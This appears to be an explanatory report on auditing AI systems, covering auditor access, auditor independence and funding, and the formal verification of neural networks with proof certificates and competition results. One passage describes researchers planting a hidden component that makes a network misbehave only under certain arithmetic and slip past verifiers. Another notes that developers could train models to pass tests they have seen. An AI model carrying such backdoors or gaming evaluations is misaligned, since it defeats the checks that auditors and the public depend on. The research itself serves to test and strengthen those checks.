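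OpenAI has not said publicly what information it believes they mishandled, so outsiders cannot judge who is right. The dismissals may still affect audits. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and feared that their phones would be searched for messages to third parties, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), which carries CNBC's reporting. Frightened employees will tell an auditor less, even if the contract permits interviews. Brundage and colleagues propose protected channels through which employees can report problems to auditors.

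### Trade secrets, security and refused access

Developers have good reasons to limit access. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from a taskforce at the British defence institute RUSI, identifies seven security risks of outside evaluation. These include theft or manipulation of the model, stolen login details, accidental exposure, and access that continues after the evaluation has ended.

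The report rates each risk separately for six kinds of access and matches it with technical, procedural or contractual controls. It aims to give evaluators only the access their task needs, for only as long as they need it. Google supported the work and frontier developers took part in the workshops, but the approach at least lets the parties negotiate over a specific risk and control. The report also calls for common terms. Hurel and colleagues count activations as grey-box access, while Apollo Research requests them as white-box access, so two contracts that provide for "grey-box access" may cover different things.

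The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, describes its member companies' practice in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). It accepts that outsiders can find real errors by re-running a developer's tests, but says full replication takes considerable time and computing power and may require techniques or infrastructure that the company can't safely share. The forum wants outside assessments to complement internal ones "where appropriate", and leaves their timing and depth to the developer.

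Other industries have ways to share secrets with outsiders. Before a merger, a restricted "clean team" may study confidential data in an isolated environment. Its members take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. Brundage and colleagues recommend similar arrangements, along with monitored devices and protected areas of processors in which neither side can see the other's material. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried using protected processor areas, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

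Some protections for the developer weaken the audit. Developers fear that evaluators could carry ideas to rivals, and one proposal under discussion is to have the developer's employees watch embedded evaluators work. But Brundage and colleagues want test environments that hide the tests from the developer, which could otherwise train its models to pass them. Another proposal under discussion would bar evaluators from working at two companies at once. This would protect trade secrets without revealing the tests, but it would reduce an already small supply of qualified auditors.

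The parties also need a rule for refused access. If a missing record always led only to an undecidable verdict, a developer with something to hide would benefit from withholding it. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as financial auditors can, and would send disputes to arbitration. This is compatible with Zhao's rule if the auditor distinguishes a log lost by accident from one the developer refuses to produce. The auditor can then count the refusal against the developer without claiming to have seen a violation.

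### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor with excellent access may still hesitate to offend a client. Brundage and colleagues want lead auditors to hold no shares in the companies they audit, to wait before moving between jobs at an auditor and a company it audits, and to avoid depending on one client for much of their income. In other fields, the threshold for such dependence is typically 10% or 15% of annual fees. Brundage and colleagues concede that this threshold may be too strict for a market with so few frontier developers.

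Anthropic's choice of Accenture shows how quickly such conflicts can arise. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, became Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator, and Anthropic will pay for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the two companies already had a joint business group. Other evaluators have argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. A harsh report could cost Faculty's parent company more than the audit fee, though this does not prove that Faculty will be lenient.

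Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose that frontier developers pay into a common fund. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and use it to select and pay assessors, who would rotate between companies. This would stop a developer from rewarding a friendly auditor directly, although the fund would still depend on the industry's money. A contribution of 0.05% of capital spending on general-purpose AI would have come to between $10 million and $50 million for each of the top companies at the time. Brundage and colleagues also consider payment by insurers, who lose money if they misjudge a risk, but they recommend no single model because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work.

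Another proposal relies on competition between licensed auditors. Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom advocates a version of it, and Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark described a similar one in 2023. The government sets standards for outcomes and licenses independent organisations to verify that developers meet them. Developers that opt in must be certified by one of these organisations, and in return they get partial protection from lawsuits. California's SB 813 follows much the same pattern.

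Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, argues that auditors in such a market would do the minimum the government requires and compete on speed and cost. His main example is the credit rating agencies before the crash of 2008, which were also government-certified. Banks paid them to rate packages of loans, and a bank that was refused the top rating could go to a more compliant agency. Buyers don't necessarily correct the problem, because a company that buys an AI system bears only part of the harm the system may do to others.

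Supporters of licensing answer, in Scholl's account, that an organisation can lose its licence if it fails to secure the required outcomes, and that competition gives each organisation a reason to improve the science of measuring safety. Hadfield and Clark would also let the private regulator impose meaningful penalties on developers. Scholl replies that the penalties on the rating agencies came about a decade late and never threatened the agencies' survival. Assigning auditors at random would stop developers from shopping for a lenient one, but he thinks it would also remove the competition that is supposed to drive improvement.

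His objection is strongest where nobody can detect a lax audit until a disaster happens. Brundage and colleagues propose an oversight body that could inspect audits and withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and they want auditors to document their methods well enough for others to repeat the work. The body could re-examine a random sample of audits each year and give more assignments to auditors whose results it confirmed. Auditors would then compete on accuracy even if developers had no say in choosing them. But the oversight body would need the same access as the original auditor, and frontier developers currently decide who gets it.

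## Checking a mathematical proof about a neural network

A developer can try to prove a claim about its network with a verifier, a program that takes a network and a property and searches for a proof or a counterexample. Hard cases can take days. If the verifier also produces a proof certificate, the auditor can check that instead of repeating the search, which is less work and doesn't require trusting the verifier or the person who ran it.

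### The verification problem

A verification problem consists of a network $f$, a set $D$ of inputs and a property $P$ of the output. The verifier has to settle whether

$$f(x)\ \text{satisfies}\ P \quad \text{for every } x \in D.$$

$D$ usually contains infinitely many inputs, so testing alone can't show that the property holds.

One common property is local robustness. For a photograph that a network classifies as a stop sign, $D$ contains every image whose colour values each differ from the photograph's by at most a small amount $\epsilon$, and $P$ requires that "stop sign" still gets the highest score. If colour values run from 0 to 1 and $\epsilon$ is 1/255, each value may change by at most one step on the usual scale of 256 levels. A network that classified every image in $D$ as a speed limit sign would also be locally robust around the photograph, even though it would be wrong.

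The rule for the braking network in the first section is a collision-avoidance property. If the required braking is 5 metres per second squared, $D$ contains every speed $v$ and gap $p$ with $p > v^2/10$, and $P$ requires the network to brake at least that hard. Verifiers commonly accept only linear inequalities, and $v^2$ is not linear, so the developer has to cut $D$ into strips by speed. For speeds between 19 and 20 metres per second, the threshold lies between 36.1 and 40 metres, so a proof that the network brakes that hard at every gap above 36.1 metres covers the whole strip. The proof must also cover some cases where the rule doesn't require braking, but narrower strips reduce this excess.

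The standard test case in the field is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that issue turn advice to aircraft. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), each network takes five numbers about the aircraft's state and returns five scores, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score. A property could specify input ranges in which another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, and require that the advice to carry on never has the lowest score.

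### A small proof in full

The units described in the first section replace a negative total with zero. This operation is called ReLU, and $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. Here is a network with one input and two such units:

$$y = 1.5 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$$

The input $x$ lies between −1 and 1, and the developer claims that $y$ is never negative. A person may notice that the two units together compute the absolute value of $x$, so $y$ is at least 0.5. A verifier can't rely on such insights in a network with thousands of units, so it calculates bounds.

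The simplest method is interval propagation, which carries a lowest and a highest possible value through the network one operation at a time:

1. Since $x$ lies between −1 and 1, so does $-x$.
2. $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ therefore lies between 0 and 1, and so does $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$.
3. $y$ is smallest when both units output 1 and largest when both output 0, so $y$ lies between −0.5 and 1.5.

This proves nothing, because the range includes negative numbers. The bounds are correct but too loose, because they allow both units to output 1 at once, which would require $x$ to be both 1 and −1.

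Splitting the problem at $x = 0$ removes the difficulty. If $x$ lies between 0 and 1, the second unit outputs 0 and the first outputs between 0 and 1, so $y$ lies between 0.5 and 1.5. If $x$ lies between −1 and 0, the first unit outputs 0 and the second outputs between 0 and 1, so $y$ has the same range. The two cases cover every allowed input, so $y$ is never negative.

A better way of calculating bounds proves the claim without a split. On the range from −1 to 1, the graph of $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ never rises above the straight line joining its two ends, and the same goes for $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$:

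$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) \le \frac{x+1}{2}, \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) \le \frac{1-x}{2}$$

When the verifier adds the two right-hand sides, $x$ cancels and the sum is 1, so $y$ is at least 0.5. This method, called linear bound propagation, records how each unit depends on the input, which interval propagation does not. In deeper networks, the gaps between the lines and the true graphs add up from layer to layer, and the verifier still has to split.

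### Why the number of cases grows so fast

A ReLU unit is active when its total is positive and inactive when its total is negative. If the bounds on the total rule out one of these states, the verifier can replace the unit with its total if active or with zero if inactive. If the bounds allow both, the unit is undecided. With $n$ undecided units there are $2^n$ combinations of states. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU units, so if all of them were undecided there would be more than $10^{90}$ combinations.

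No known method avoids this growth in every case. In their 2017 paper on the verifier Reluplex, Katz and colleagues showed that finding a violation is NP-complete for ReLU networks and linear properties. This means that anyone can check a proposed violation quickly by running the network on it, and that many notoriously hard problems can be rewritten as questions about a network.

The easiest way to see this is with a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The task is to decide whether a set of variables can each be made true or false so that every clause in a list, such as "a or b or not c", holds. A network can represent the puzzle as follows.

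- Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false.
- Each clause becomes a unit. For "a or b or not c", $\mathrm{ReLU}(c - a - b)$ is 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds.
- The first output is 1 minus the sum of these units, so it reaches 1 only if every clause holds.
- The second output adds up $\mathrm{ReLU}(a) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2a-1)$ over all the variables. Each such term is zero when the variable is 0 or 1 and positive in between, which exposes attempts to cheat with values like 0.5.

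The 3-SAT puzzle has a solution exactly when some input makes the network's first output 1 and its second 0. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether such an input exists would solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, and nobody has found a way to do that. VNN-COMP, the annual competition between verifiers, uses 100 networks built in much the same way, with up to 100 variables each, because their designer knows the right answers in advance.

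NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and trained networks are often easier. Most verifiers exploit this with branch and bound:

1. Calculate bounds for all of $D$. If they prove the property, stop.
2. Look for an input that violates the property. If there is one, stop.
3. Otherwise choose an undecided unit, or a range of one input, and split the problem in two.
4. Return to the first step for each part, using the tighter bounds that the split provides.

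The verifier stops splitting a branch as soon as the bounds prove the property there, and skips every combination below it. If that happens after it has fixed 10 of 40 undecided units, it skips $2^{30}$ combinations, about a billion. With tighter bounds, the verifier also decides some units without splitting them. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the best verifiers are converging on branch and bound with linear bounds calculated on graphics processors. The winner in 2025, α,β-CROWN, automatically adjusts the slopes of its linear bounds to tighten them.

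### What a certificate contains

Making verifiers fast has made them complicated. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues) points out that verifiers have bugs and rounding errors that an attacker can exploit, and that proving a mature verifier correct would be close to infeasible. An auditor also can't tell from an output file whether the verifier printed the word "proven" or the developer typed it. Proof-carrying code solved the same problem for ordinary programs.

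A violation is easy to check because the verifier can return the input that causes it. The auditor confirms that the input is in $D$, runs the network on it and looks at the output.

An impossibility needs a different kind of evidence. Suppose someone claims that no number satisfies both

$$x \le 1 \quad\text{and}\quad -x \le -2.$$

Adding the two lines gives $0 \le -1$, which is false, so no such $x$ exists. Other constraints may need to be multiplied before they are added. For example, doubling $x \le 1$ and adding it to $-2x \le -6$ gives $0 \le -4$. By Farkas' lemma, whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution, some choice of multipliers makes them add up to a contradiction. Finding the multipliers may take a lot of searching, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition.

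The small network above can now have a complete certificate. The verifier assumes that a violation exists and derives a contradiction in each half.

| Case | What $y \le 0$ would require | What the input range gives | Multipliers | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x \ge 0$, so $y = 1.5 - x$ | $-x \le -1.5$ | $x \le 1$ | 1 and 1 | $0 \le -0.5$ |
| $x \le 0$, so $y = 1.5 + x$ | $x \le -1.5$ | $-x \le 1$ | 1 and 1 | $0 \le -0.5$ |

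The certificate records one split and four multipliers. The checker confirms that the two cases cover every input, that each constraint comes from the network, the input range or the supposed violation, and that both sums are contradictions. For a larger network, the certificate is a tree with a split at every fork and a list of multipliers at the end of every branch. The checker doesn't have to choose the splits or find the multipliers, so it can be far simpler than the verifier.

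### A checker with its own proof

If the checker has a bug, the auditor can't rely on its result. Marabou, a verifier that can produce these certificates, came with a C++ checker that nobody had proven correct. Desmartin and colleagues wrote a replacement in Imandra, which is both a programming language and a tool for proving things about programs. They used it to prove that if the new checker accepts a certificate, no input satisfies the constraints at the root of the certificate's tree. The new checker also uses exact arithmetic, so rounding errors can't create an apparent contradiction where none exists.

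Desmartin and colleagues tested the Imandra checker on two sets of small networks. Those in the first set have 137 ReLU units and predict collisions between two vehicles, and those in the second have 32 and steer a robot. The Imandra checker accepted all 456 certificates it was given, as did the C++ checker, but it was much slower. Marabou took about 5.5 seconds on average to settle a question. The C++ checker then needed at most a few hundredths of a second to check the answer, while the Imandra checker needed about 25 seconds. Checking with Imandra therefore takes longer than proving, unlike in Necula's proof-carrying code, though it is still practical for networks of this size. Desmartin and colleagues left out certificates of 5 megabytes or more and switched off some of Marabou's optimisations, so their timings don't show how the checker would perform on a difficult proof. They attribute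 part of the delay to data structures better suited to proving than to speed, and expect improvements.

### Proofs in a standard format

Marabou writes its certificates in its own format, so an auditor can only use checkers written for Marabou. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents a verifier built on Marabou that writes its proofs in Alethe, a format that general-purpose logic solvers already use. An auditor can check these proofs with Carcara, an Alethe checker that other researchers had already written. Nobody has formally proven Carcara correct, but it uses exact arithmetic and is much smaller than PICID. An auditor who wants more certainty can translate Alethe proofs into the language of Isabelle, an established theorem prover.

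Each step of an Alethe proof names the rule it applies and the earlier steps it relies on, and the last step is a contradiction. Such proofs are long. Isac and colleagues' printed example, for a toy network with two ReLU units, takes up about fifty lines.

PICID also uses the multipliers to shorten its search. Suppose it has fixed the states of 20 units when it reaches a contradiction, but only three of those states contributed to the sum. Then PICID can rule out every combination that includes those three states at once, because none of them can produce a violation. On questions where the property holds, this made PICID 2.3 to 5 times as fast as Marabou on average, without parallel computing.

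The developers report that over 99% of PICID's proofs were valid. This figure leaves out proofs that Carcara could not finish checking and properties for which PICID produced no proof. In the version that ran on 16 processor cores, PICID declared 598 properties proven across four sets of test questions:

| Outcome | Number of properties |
|---|---|
| Carcara confirmed the whole proof | 527 |
| Carcara ran out of time or memory | 12 |
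| The proof had gaps, which PICID had marked | 3 |
| Carcara found an error | 2 |
| PICID settled the question while simplifying it and wrote no proof | 54 |

An auditor would therefore have received a fully checked proof for 88% of the properties. At least one of the remaining results was wrong. PICID reported that a property held for a network used in control systems, but Marabou found a violation. An auditor relying on PICID's verdict alone would have accepted the false claim, but the certificate marked gaps at the steps PICID could not justify, which narrow down where the error could be.

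Requiring certificates also limits which questions a developer can settle. On the ACAS Xu networks, PICID settled 155 of 180 questions with up to 90 minutes for each. In the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN settled all 186 questions in its set with a limit of 116 seconds each, though it ran on a graphics processor and didn't have to write proofs. PICID avoids the linear bounds that make such verifiers fast, because those bounds are hard to turn into detailed proofs. NeuralSAT, another fast verifier, writes certificates, but in its own format. Its checker repeatedly calls an optimisation program that uses rounded arithmetic, so it can make the same errors as the verifier.

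### Making proofs smaller

Much of a typical proof is unnecessary. While searching, a verifier records every tighter bound it finds in case it needs it later. For example, if a unit's output is at most 5, its total is also at most 5, so the verifier can tighten an earlier bound of 7 on the total. The certificate must justify each recorded bound, even though many never contribute to a contradiction.

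*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that removes unneeded notes from a proof by working backwards. Starting from the contradiction at the end of a branch, the method lists the bounds used in the sum, then the notes those bounds came from, then the notes behind those, and so on. It then tries to drop some of the remaining dependencies, and deletes every note that is not needed. The best version made proofs 37% to 82% smaller on average, depending on the test set, and cut checking time by 30% to 88%. It added 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time. This trade-off suits an audit, since the developer spends the extra time once and every auditor who repeats the check saves time. PICID uses a variant of the method.

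### The 2025 competition

VNN-COMP gives auditors the best public evidence of what verifiers can do and how often they err. In 2025 eight teams entered and one withdrew. The organisers ran the tools automatically on rented computers of equal cost, and the teams had to finalise their settings before they saw the final questions. Each question consisted of a network, a property and a time limit, and came from one of 25 sets, called benchmarks. The regular track consisted of the 16 benchmarks that at least half the teams had voted to include.

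A tool earned 10 points for a correct answer, lost 150 for a wrong one, and got nothing if it gave no answer. It would therefore gain on average by guessing if more than 15 in 16 of its guesses were right, and that standard is far too lenient for a safety-critical system such as a brake.

α,β-CROWN answered 2,575 of the 2,699 questions in the regular track, or 95%. The figure depends heavily on the choice of questions, since 1,080 of them concerned two tiny networks that classify sentences. The table gives its results on seven of the 25 benchmarks.

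| Benchmark | Parameters | Property holds | Property violated | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP, sentence classification | 4,000 | 433 | 647 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu, collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| ViT, small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 905,000 to 1.7 million | 0 | 43 | 2 |
| CIFAR-100, image classification | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 | 29 | 71 |
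| TinyImageNet, image classification | 3.6 million | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| VGGNet16, image classification | 138 million | 17 | 1 | 0 |

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN answered all 18 questions about VGGNet16, the largest network, though some of those questions allowed only a single pixel to change. It answered fewer than two-thirds of the questions about the vision transformers, which are about two thousand times smaller. Transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU, and the benchmark's designers had removed the questions that a simpler method could answer. They had also made the transformers shallow and narrow so that verifiers could handle them, and these networks classified only about 60% of images correctly. No network in the competition was close to the size of a large language model.

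In the traffic-sign benchmark, α,β-CROWN found a violation in every case it settled. A developer trying to prove a property may well find that it is false, and an auditor should ask for those results too.

### Wrong answers from verifiers

The organisers usually did not know the right answer. If two tools disagreed, the one reporting a violation had to supply an input that caused it, and the organisers ran the network on that input. Some of these inputs violated the property on the tool's computer but not on the organisers', because different hardware rounds numbers differently. Kaulen and colleagues therefore published two counts of wrong answers, one strict and one that accepted a violation to within a millionth. Both counts include reported violations that came without a usable input.

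| Verifier | Wrong answers, strict count | Wrong answers, with tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |

The strict count must be too low. Under it, α,β-CROWN found 647 violations and SobolBox proved 795 properties in the safeNLP benchmark, which had only 1,080 questions, so at least 362 must have counted as both violated and proven. SobolBox tests a network on sampled inputs, and its maker describes its verdict that a property holds as "high-confidence but unsound", so that verdict is not a proof. The tolerant count may be slightly too high, because it can treat a property as violated when the network only just satisfies it.

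NNV declared the property proven in 190 of 200 CIFAR-100 cases and came first under the strict count. With the tolerance, 19 of those answers were wrong and its score fell to zero. The NNV team had recently added a statistical method for larger networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the errors.

One benchmark, SoundnessBench, consisted of 50 properties, in each of which the designers had hidden a violation. CORA wrongly declared 18 of them proven and NeuralSAT 12, and both tools received points for these false proofs under the strict count. α,β-CROWN found all 50 violations, though its team had designed the benchmark.

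α,β-CROWN's clean record is reassuring, but it means only that no rival produced an accepted counterexample to any of its proofs. Nobody would have noticed a violation that all the tools missed. The competition did not require certificates, though the organisers describe requiring them as a longer-term goal. They planned to present the next edition's results in Lisbon on 24 and 25 July 2026 (Wooding, 2026, *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*).

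### What the auditor does with the package

Suppose the developer of the braking network delivers the weights, the property and a certificate. The auditor can proceed in four steps.

1. **Match the files.** The auditor checks the weight file against the developer's published hash, and records the hashes of the property file, the certificate and the checker for any second auditor.

2. **Read the specification.** The auditor checks that the input ranges, the units and the required output match the claim in words. In VNN-LIB, the competition's file format, the file describes a violation, so the desired result is "unsatisfiable", and a careless reader can get the property backwards. $D$ must also contain the cases that matter. If a typing error requires the gap to be both above 40 metres and below 4, no input qualifies and every property is true of the network. Running the network on a few inputs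 from $D$ guards against this.

3. **Run the checker.** The auditor accepts the property as proven only if the checker confirms every step. A proof with gaps, or one that exhausts the computer's memory, leaves the claim undecidable in Zhao's sense. If the developer reports a violation instead, the auditor runs the network on the input supplied.

4. **List the assumptions.** PICID's proofs start from constraints that the verifier has already simplified, and no proof covers the simplification. The auditor can derive the constraints from the weight file independently and compare them, or else must record the simplification as an assumption. The list should also include the correctness of the checker, and the fact that the proof concerns a network computing with exact numbers while the one in the car rounds them.

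## Judging whether the proof covers the deployed system

If the checker accepts every step of the certificate for the braking network, the auditor knows that a mathematical function has the stated property when computed exactly. But the developer's claim is about a car, whose computer rounds numbers, whose sensors measure the road imperfectly, and which meets situations that the property may not cover.

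### Addition on a real computer

Computers usually store numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. The common double-precision format keeps 53 binary digits, so just above $2^{53}$, about nine quadrillion, it can represent only even numbers. The usual rounding rule turns $2^{53}+1$ into $2^{53}$. A computer working from left to right therefore gets

$$2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53} = 0 \qquad\text{but}\qquad 2^{53} - 2^{53} + 1 = 1.$$

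Both sums equal 1 in exact arithmetic. A unit in a neural network may add thousands of products, in an order that depends on the processor, the software library and the number of inputs processed at once. A graphics processor splits long sums among parallel workers and may combine their results in a different order each time, so the same machine can produce different outputs for the same input.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish theoretical from practical soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the output that exact arithmetic would give. It is practically sound if they contain every output that the deployed network can produce. The paper proves that theoretical soundness doesn't guarantee practical soundness, even when the verifier rounds all its bounds outwards.

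The sums above show this. Interval propagation in the order $2^{53} - 2^{53} + 1$ involves no rounding and returns the range from 1 to 1. A deployed system that computes $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$ outputs 0, which is outside that range. If the verifier follows the deployed system's order, it places $2^{53}+1$ between $2^{53}$ and $2^{53}+2$, and the final result between 0 and 2, which covers both answers. A verifier that doesn't know the order would have to find one that gives the lowest possible result. Adding the numbers from largest to smallest doesn't always give that result, and Szász and colleagues suspect that the search is NP-hard in general. Using exact arithmetic in the verifier or the checker doesn't help either, because the deployed network still rounds.

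To test real verifiers, researchers hid a small component in a network that reads handwritten digits. The component reacts to how the computer does arithmetic. In some environments it stays inactive, and in others it makes the network give wrong answers. Each version's weights and test images stayed the same across environments. One version classified 98.11% of the images correctly with 64-bit numbers and 0.11% with 32-bit numbers. Another, running in the same software on a graphics processor, classified 0.11% correctly when it received images one at a time and 98.11% when it received them in batches of ten.

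Szász and colleagues ran eight verifiers in ten configurations on the first 100 test images. All ten configurations caught the easiest of the order-sensitive networks, and six missed a harder one. All ten missed the two hardest networks, one that reacts to precision and one that reacts to a rare order of addition. The tests show that verifiers would miss a network like the second, but not that an ordinary computer would make it misbehave, since it never did so in any of the eight environments the researchers tried.

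Differences this large arise only when somebody sabotages the network. Without sabotage, rounding usually matters only when an output lies very close to a threshold, though Shanmugavelu and colleagues (2025) found inputs whose classification changes when only the order of operations changes. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the organisers now settle such borderline cases by running every supposed violation in one fixed version of the software. If the output breaks the property only when they allow a tolerance of one ten-thousandth, the tool that reported the violation keeps its points, but the result doesn't count against a rival's proof. They concede that this makes verdicts reproducible but still dependent on the implementation.

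Szász and colleagues state a condition under which a practically sound verifier could exist, though they don't offer one. The deployment environment must be deterministic, and the verifier must follow its exact order of operations, precision and rounding. A brake controller that runs on one certified chip can meet that condition, but a chatbot whose batch size changes with the number of customers online can't, at least on current systems. Another option is fixed-point arithmetic, which works with scaled whole numbers, because whole numbers add up to the same total in any order as long as the total fits in memory.

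A developer that doesn't know the order can widen every sum by a worst-case rounding error. For $n$ numbers, a textbook bound that holds in any order is approximately

$$(n-1)\,u\,\big(|x_1| + \dots + |x_n|\big),$$

where $u$ is $2^{-53}$ in double precision. For the sum above it comes to about 4, so the range runs from −3 to 5. This covers the wrong answer but is too wide to be useful. With weights of ordinary size the widening is often tiny, and a property with some slack survives it. The developer still has to know the lowest precision in use, and the bound fails if the library replaces plain addition with some cleverer method.

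The auditor should also ask which file the verifier read. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) reports that verifiers generally work on a translation of the network into ONNX, a common exchange format. The ONNX documentation describes convolution, the central operation of many image networks, in one sentence, saying that the operator takes an input and a filter "and computes the output". Two programs can therefore interpret the same file differently. A working group has begun to write a stricter version of ONNX for safety-related systems, and VNN-LIB, the language used to specify the properties to be verified, got a formal grammar in 2026.

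### The car around the network

The property from the previous section concerns the network alone: given these inputs, it brakes this hard. The claim that the car doesn't collide also depends on the car. Engineers call the thing under control the plant, and a proof about network and plant together is called closed-loop verification. It needs equations for how the plant responds to commands, and usually proceeds as follows:

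1. Start with a set of possible states, such as ranges for the positions and speeds of both cars.
2. Calculate bounds on the network's command for all the states in the set.
3. Use the plant's equations to find a new set that contains every state the system could reach before the next command.
4. Repeat from the new set until the time limit, and confirm that none of the sets includes an unsafe state.

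The exact set of reachable states usually has a complicated shape, so the tool encloses it in a larger set with a simpler shape. The excess carries over into the next step. After enough steps, the sets may be so large that they include collisions that could never happen, and the tool gives no answer.

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a friendly competition in which four tools attempted twelve such problems. In one, which resembles the braking example, a network with five layers of 20 units controls a car that is following another at about 30 metres per second when the car in front suddenly slows down. The network issues a command every tenth of a second. The tools had to prove that, for the next five seconds, the gap stays above 10 metres plus the distance the rear car covers in 1.4 seconds. All four proved it, taking between 0.12 and 3.2 seconds.

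The proof covers one manoeuvre that starts with a gap of 79 to 100 metres. It assumes that the network receives the exact gap and speeds, and that the equations describe the car. Other problems in the competition were harder, or had answers that depended on the model:

| System | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | Three tools proved the property. The fourth found a violation, because it modelled the network as updating its command continuously instead of every 0.05 seconds. |
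| Aircraft collision avoidance, own aircraft descending at 22.5 feet per second | Safe if the pilot always picks the middle of the permitted accelerations. Unsafe if the pilot always picks the worst. |
| Robot steering past an obstacle | CORA needed 412 seconds for a network with standard training and 2.3 seconds for one trained to tolerate uncertainty about its state. |
| Spacecraft docking | Neither tool that reported a result could prove the property, although simulations indicated that the network behaves correctly. |

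The networks had at most about a thousand units, and the set of solved problems had barely changed since 2025. However, Holzinger and Ladner (2026), in *ARCH-COMP'26 Repeatability Evaluation Report*, judged the results of all four tools repeatable.

A modelling choice that looks like a technicality reversed the verdict on the pendulum, so an auditor should compare the control interval in the proof with the one in the product, and ask for measurements that support the plant's equations. Suppose a proof about the car assumes braking of 5 metres per second squared, but the tyres provide only 3 on a wet road. At a closing speed of 20 metres per second, the car then needs 67 metres to brake instead of 40. A runtime monitor derived from the proof can also check the proof's assumptions as the car drives.

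Cameras are harder to model than tyres because nobody has an equation that turns a road into pixels. One workaround is to train a second network to generate the images. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark in which an aircraft uses a camera to steer itself along a taxiway. Its designers connected an image generator to the steering network. The combined network's inputs are the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading, and two numbers that represent variation in the surroundings. The verifier can then cover every image the generator produces for a given range of these inputs. The proof doesn't cover images the generator can't produce, which may include those taken through a dirty lens.

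### What the property leaves out

Local robustness is popular partly because a developer can state it for any labelled photograph without knowing anything about what the photograph shows. But a proof for a thousand photographs of stop signs does not cover other photographs of stop signs, even one of the same sign from a slightly different angle, because the new angle changes many pixels by more than the proof allows.

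Developers would prefer to prove a property for every input the network will receive in use. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that in most cases nobody can define that set mathematically, so developers approximate it with small regions around the training examples. Developers may then report the share of test images for which the proof succeeds. This share may be a fair prediction of the success rate on similar photographs, but it gives the auditor only a statistical estimate for any particular new image.

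Broader properties are possible when the inputs have a clear meaning. The engineers of the ACAS Xu aircraft software could write rules about distances and angles because its network receives these as inputs. Another benchmark in the 2026 competition requires a safety property to hold for every state within given limits, but its control systems have only two to six state variables.

Language is much more difficult. The competition's benchmark on sentences addresses two hazards: a chatbot that conceals that it is a machine, and one that gives harmful medical advice. According to Ladner and colleagues, its designers reworded each sentence in several ways and used a language model to turn every version into a list of 30 numbers. They then drew the smallest box that contains those lists. The verifier must show that a small network gives every point in the box the right label. Some points in the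 box may not correspond to any sentence, and a rewording that the designers didn't think of may lie outside it. The proof also doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers.

Even a perfect proof of this kind would cover only a classifier that filters questions. Proving that a chatbot's answers are harmless would require a formal definition of harm, and there is no agreed one. The same explanation of a drug's lethal dose may protect one reader and endanger another. Kekatos and colleagues found a similar gap in research on automated fact-checking. None of the 121 works they reviewed formally specified how to put a claim into checkable form or how to correct a verdict after publication, although human fact-checkers routinely do both.

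It may be possible to define a good procedure even when nobody can define a good outcome. Kekatos and colleagues observe that four of the five commitments in the fact-checkers' own code concern process, such as openness about sources. The email policy in Zhao's example also concerns process, so a program can check that every email sent had a recorded permission, even though it can't check that the emails were harmless.

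### Size, and what people have proved about transformers

The largest network in the 2026 verification competition was again VGGNet16, which has 138 million parameters. Kimi K2, a language model whose weights Moonshot AI published in 2025, has about a trillion, more than 7,000 times as many. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces also has $10^{50}$ possible prompts that are only ten pieces long.

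Developers can train networks to make proofs about them easier, but those networks perform worse. Ladner and colleagues report results for image classifiers that are among the best of this kind. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, one classified 83.5% of the test images correctly, while ordinary networks classify more than 95% correctly. For 66% of the images, a verifier could also prove that changing the colour values by up to 2/255 would not alter the correct answer. On a harder set with 200 categories, the corresponding network classified 41% correctly, and a verifier could prove its answers robust for 28%. The strongest verifier ran out of time on 5% of the questions about these networks, even with nearly 17 minutes for each.

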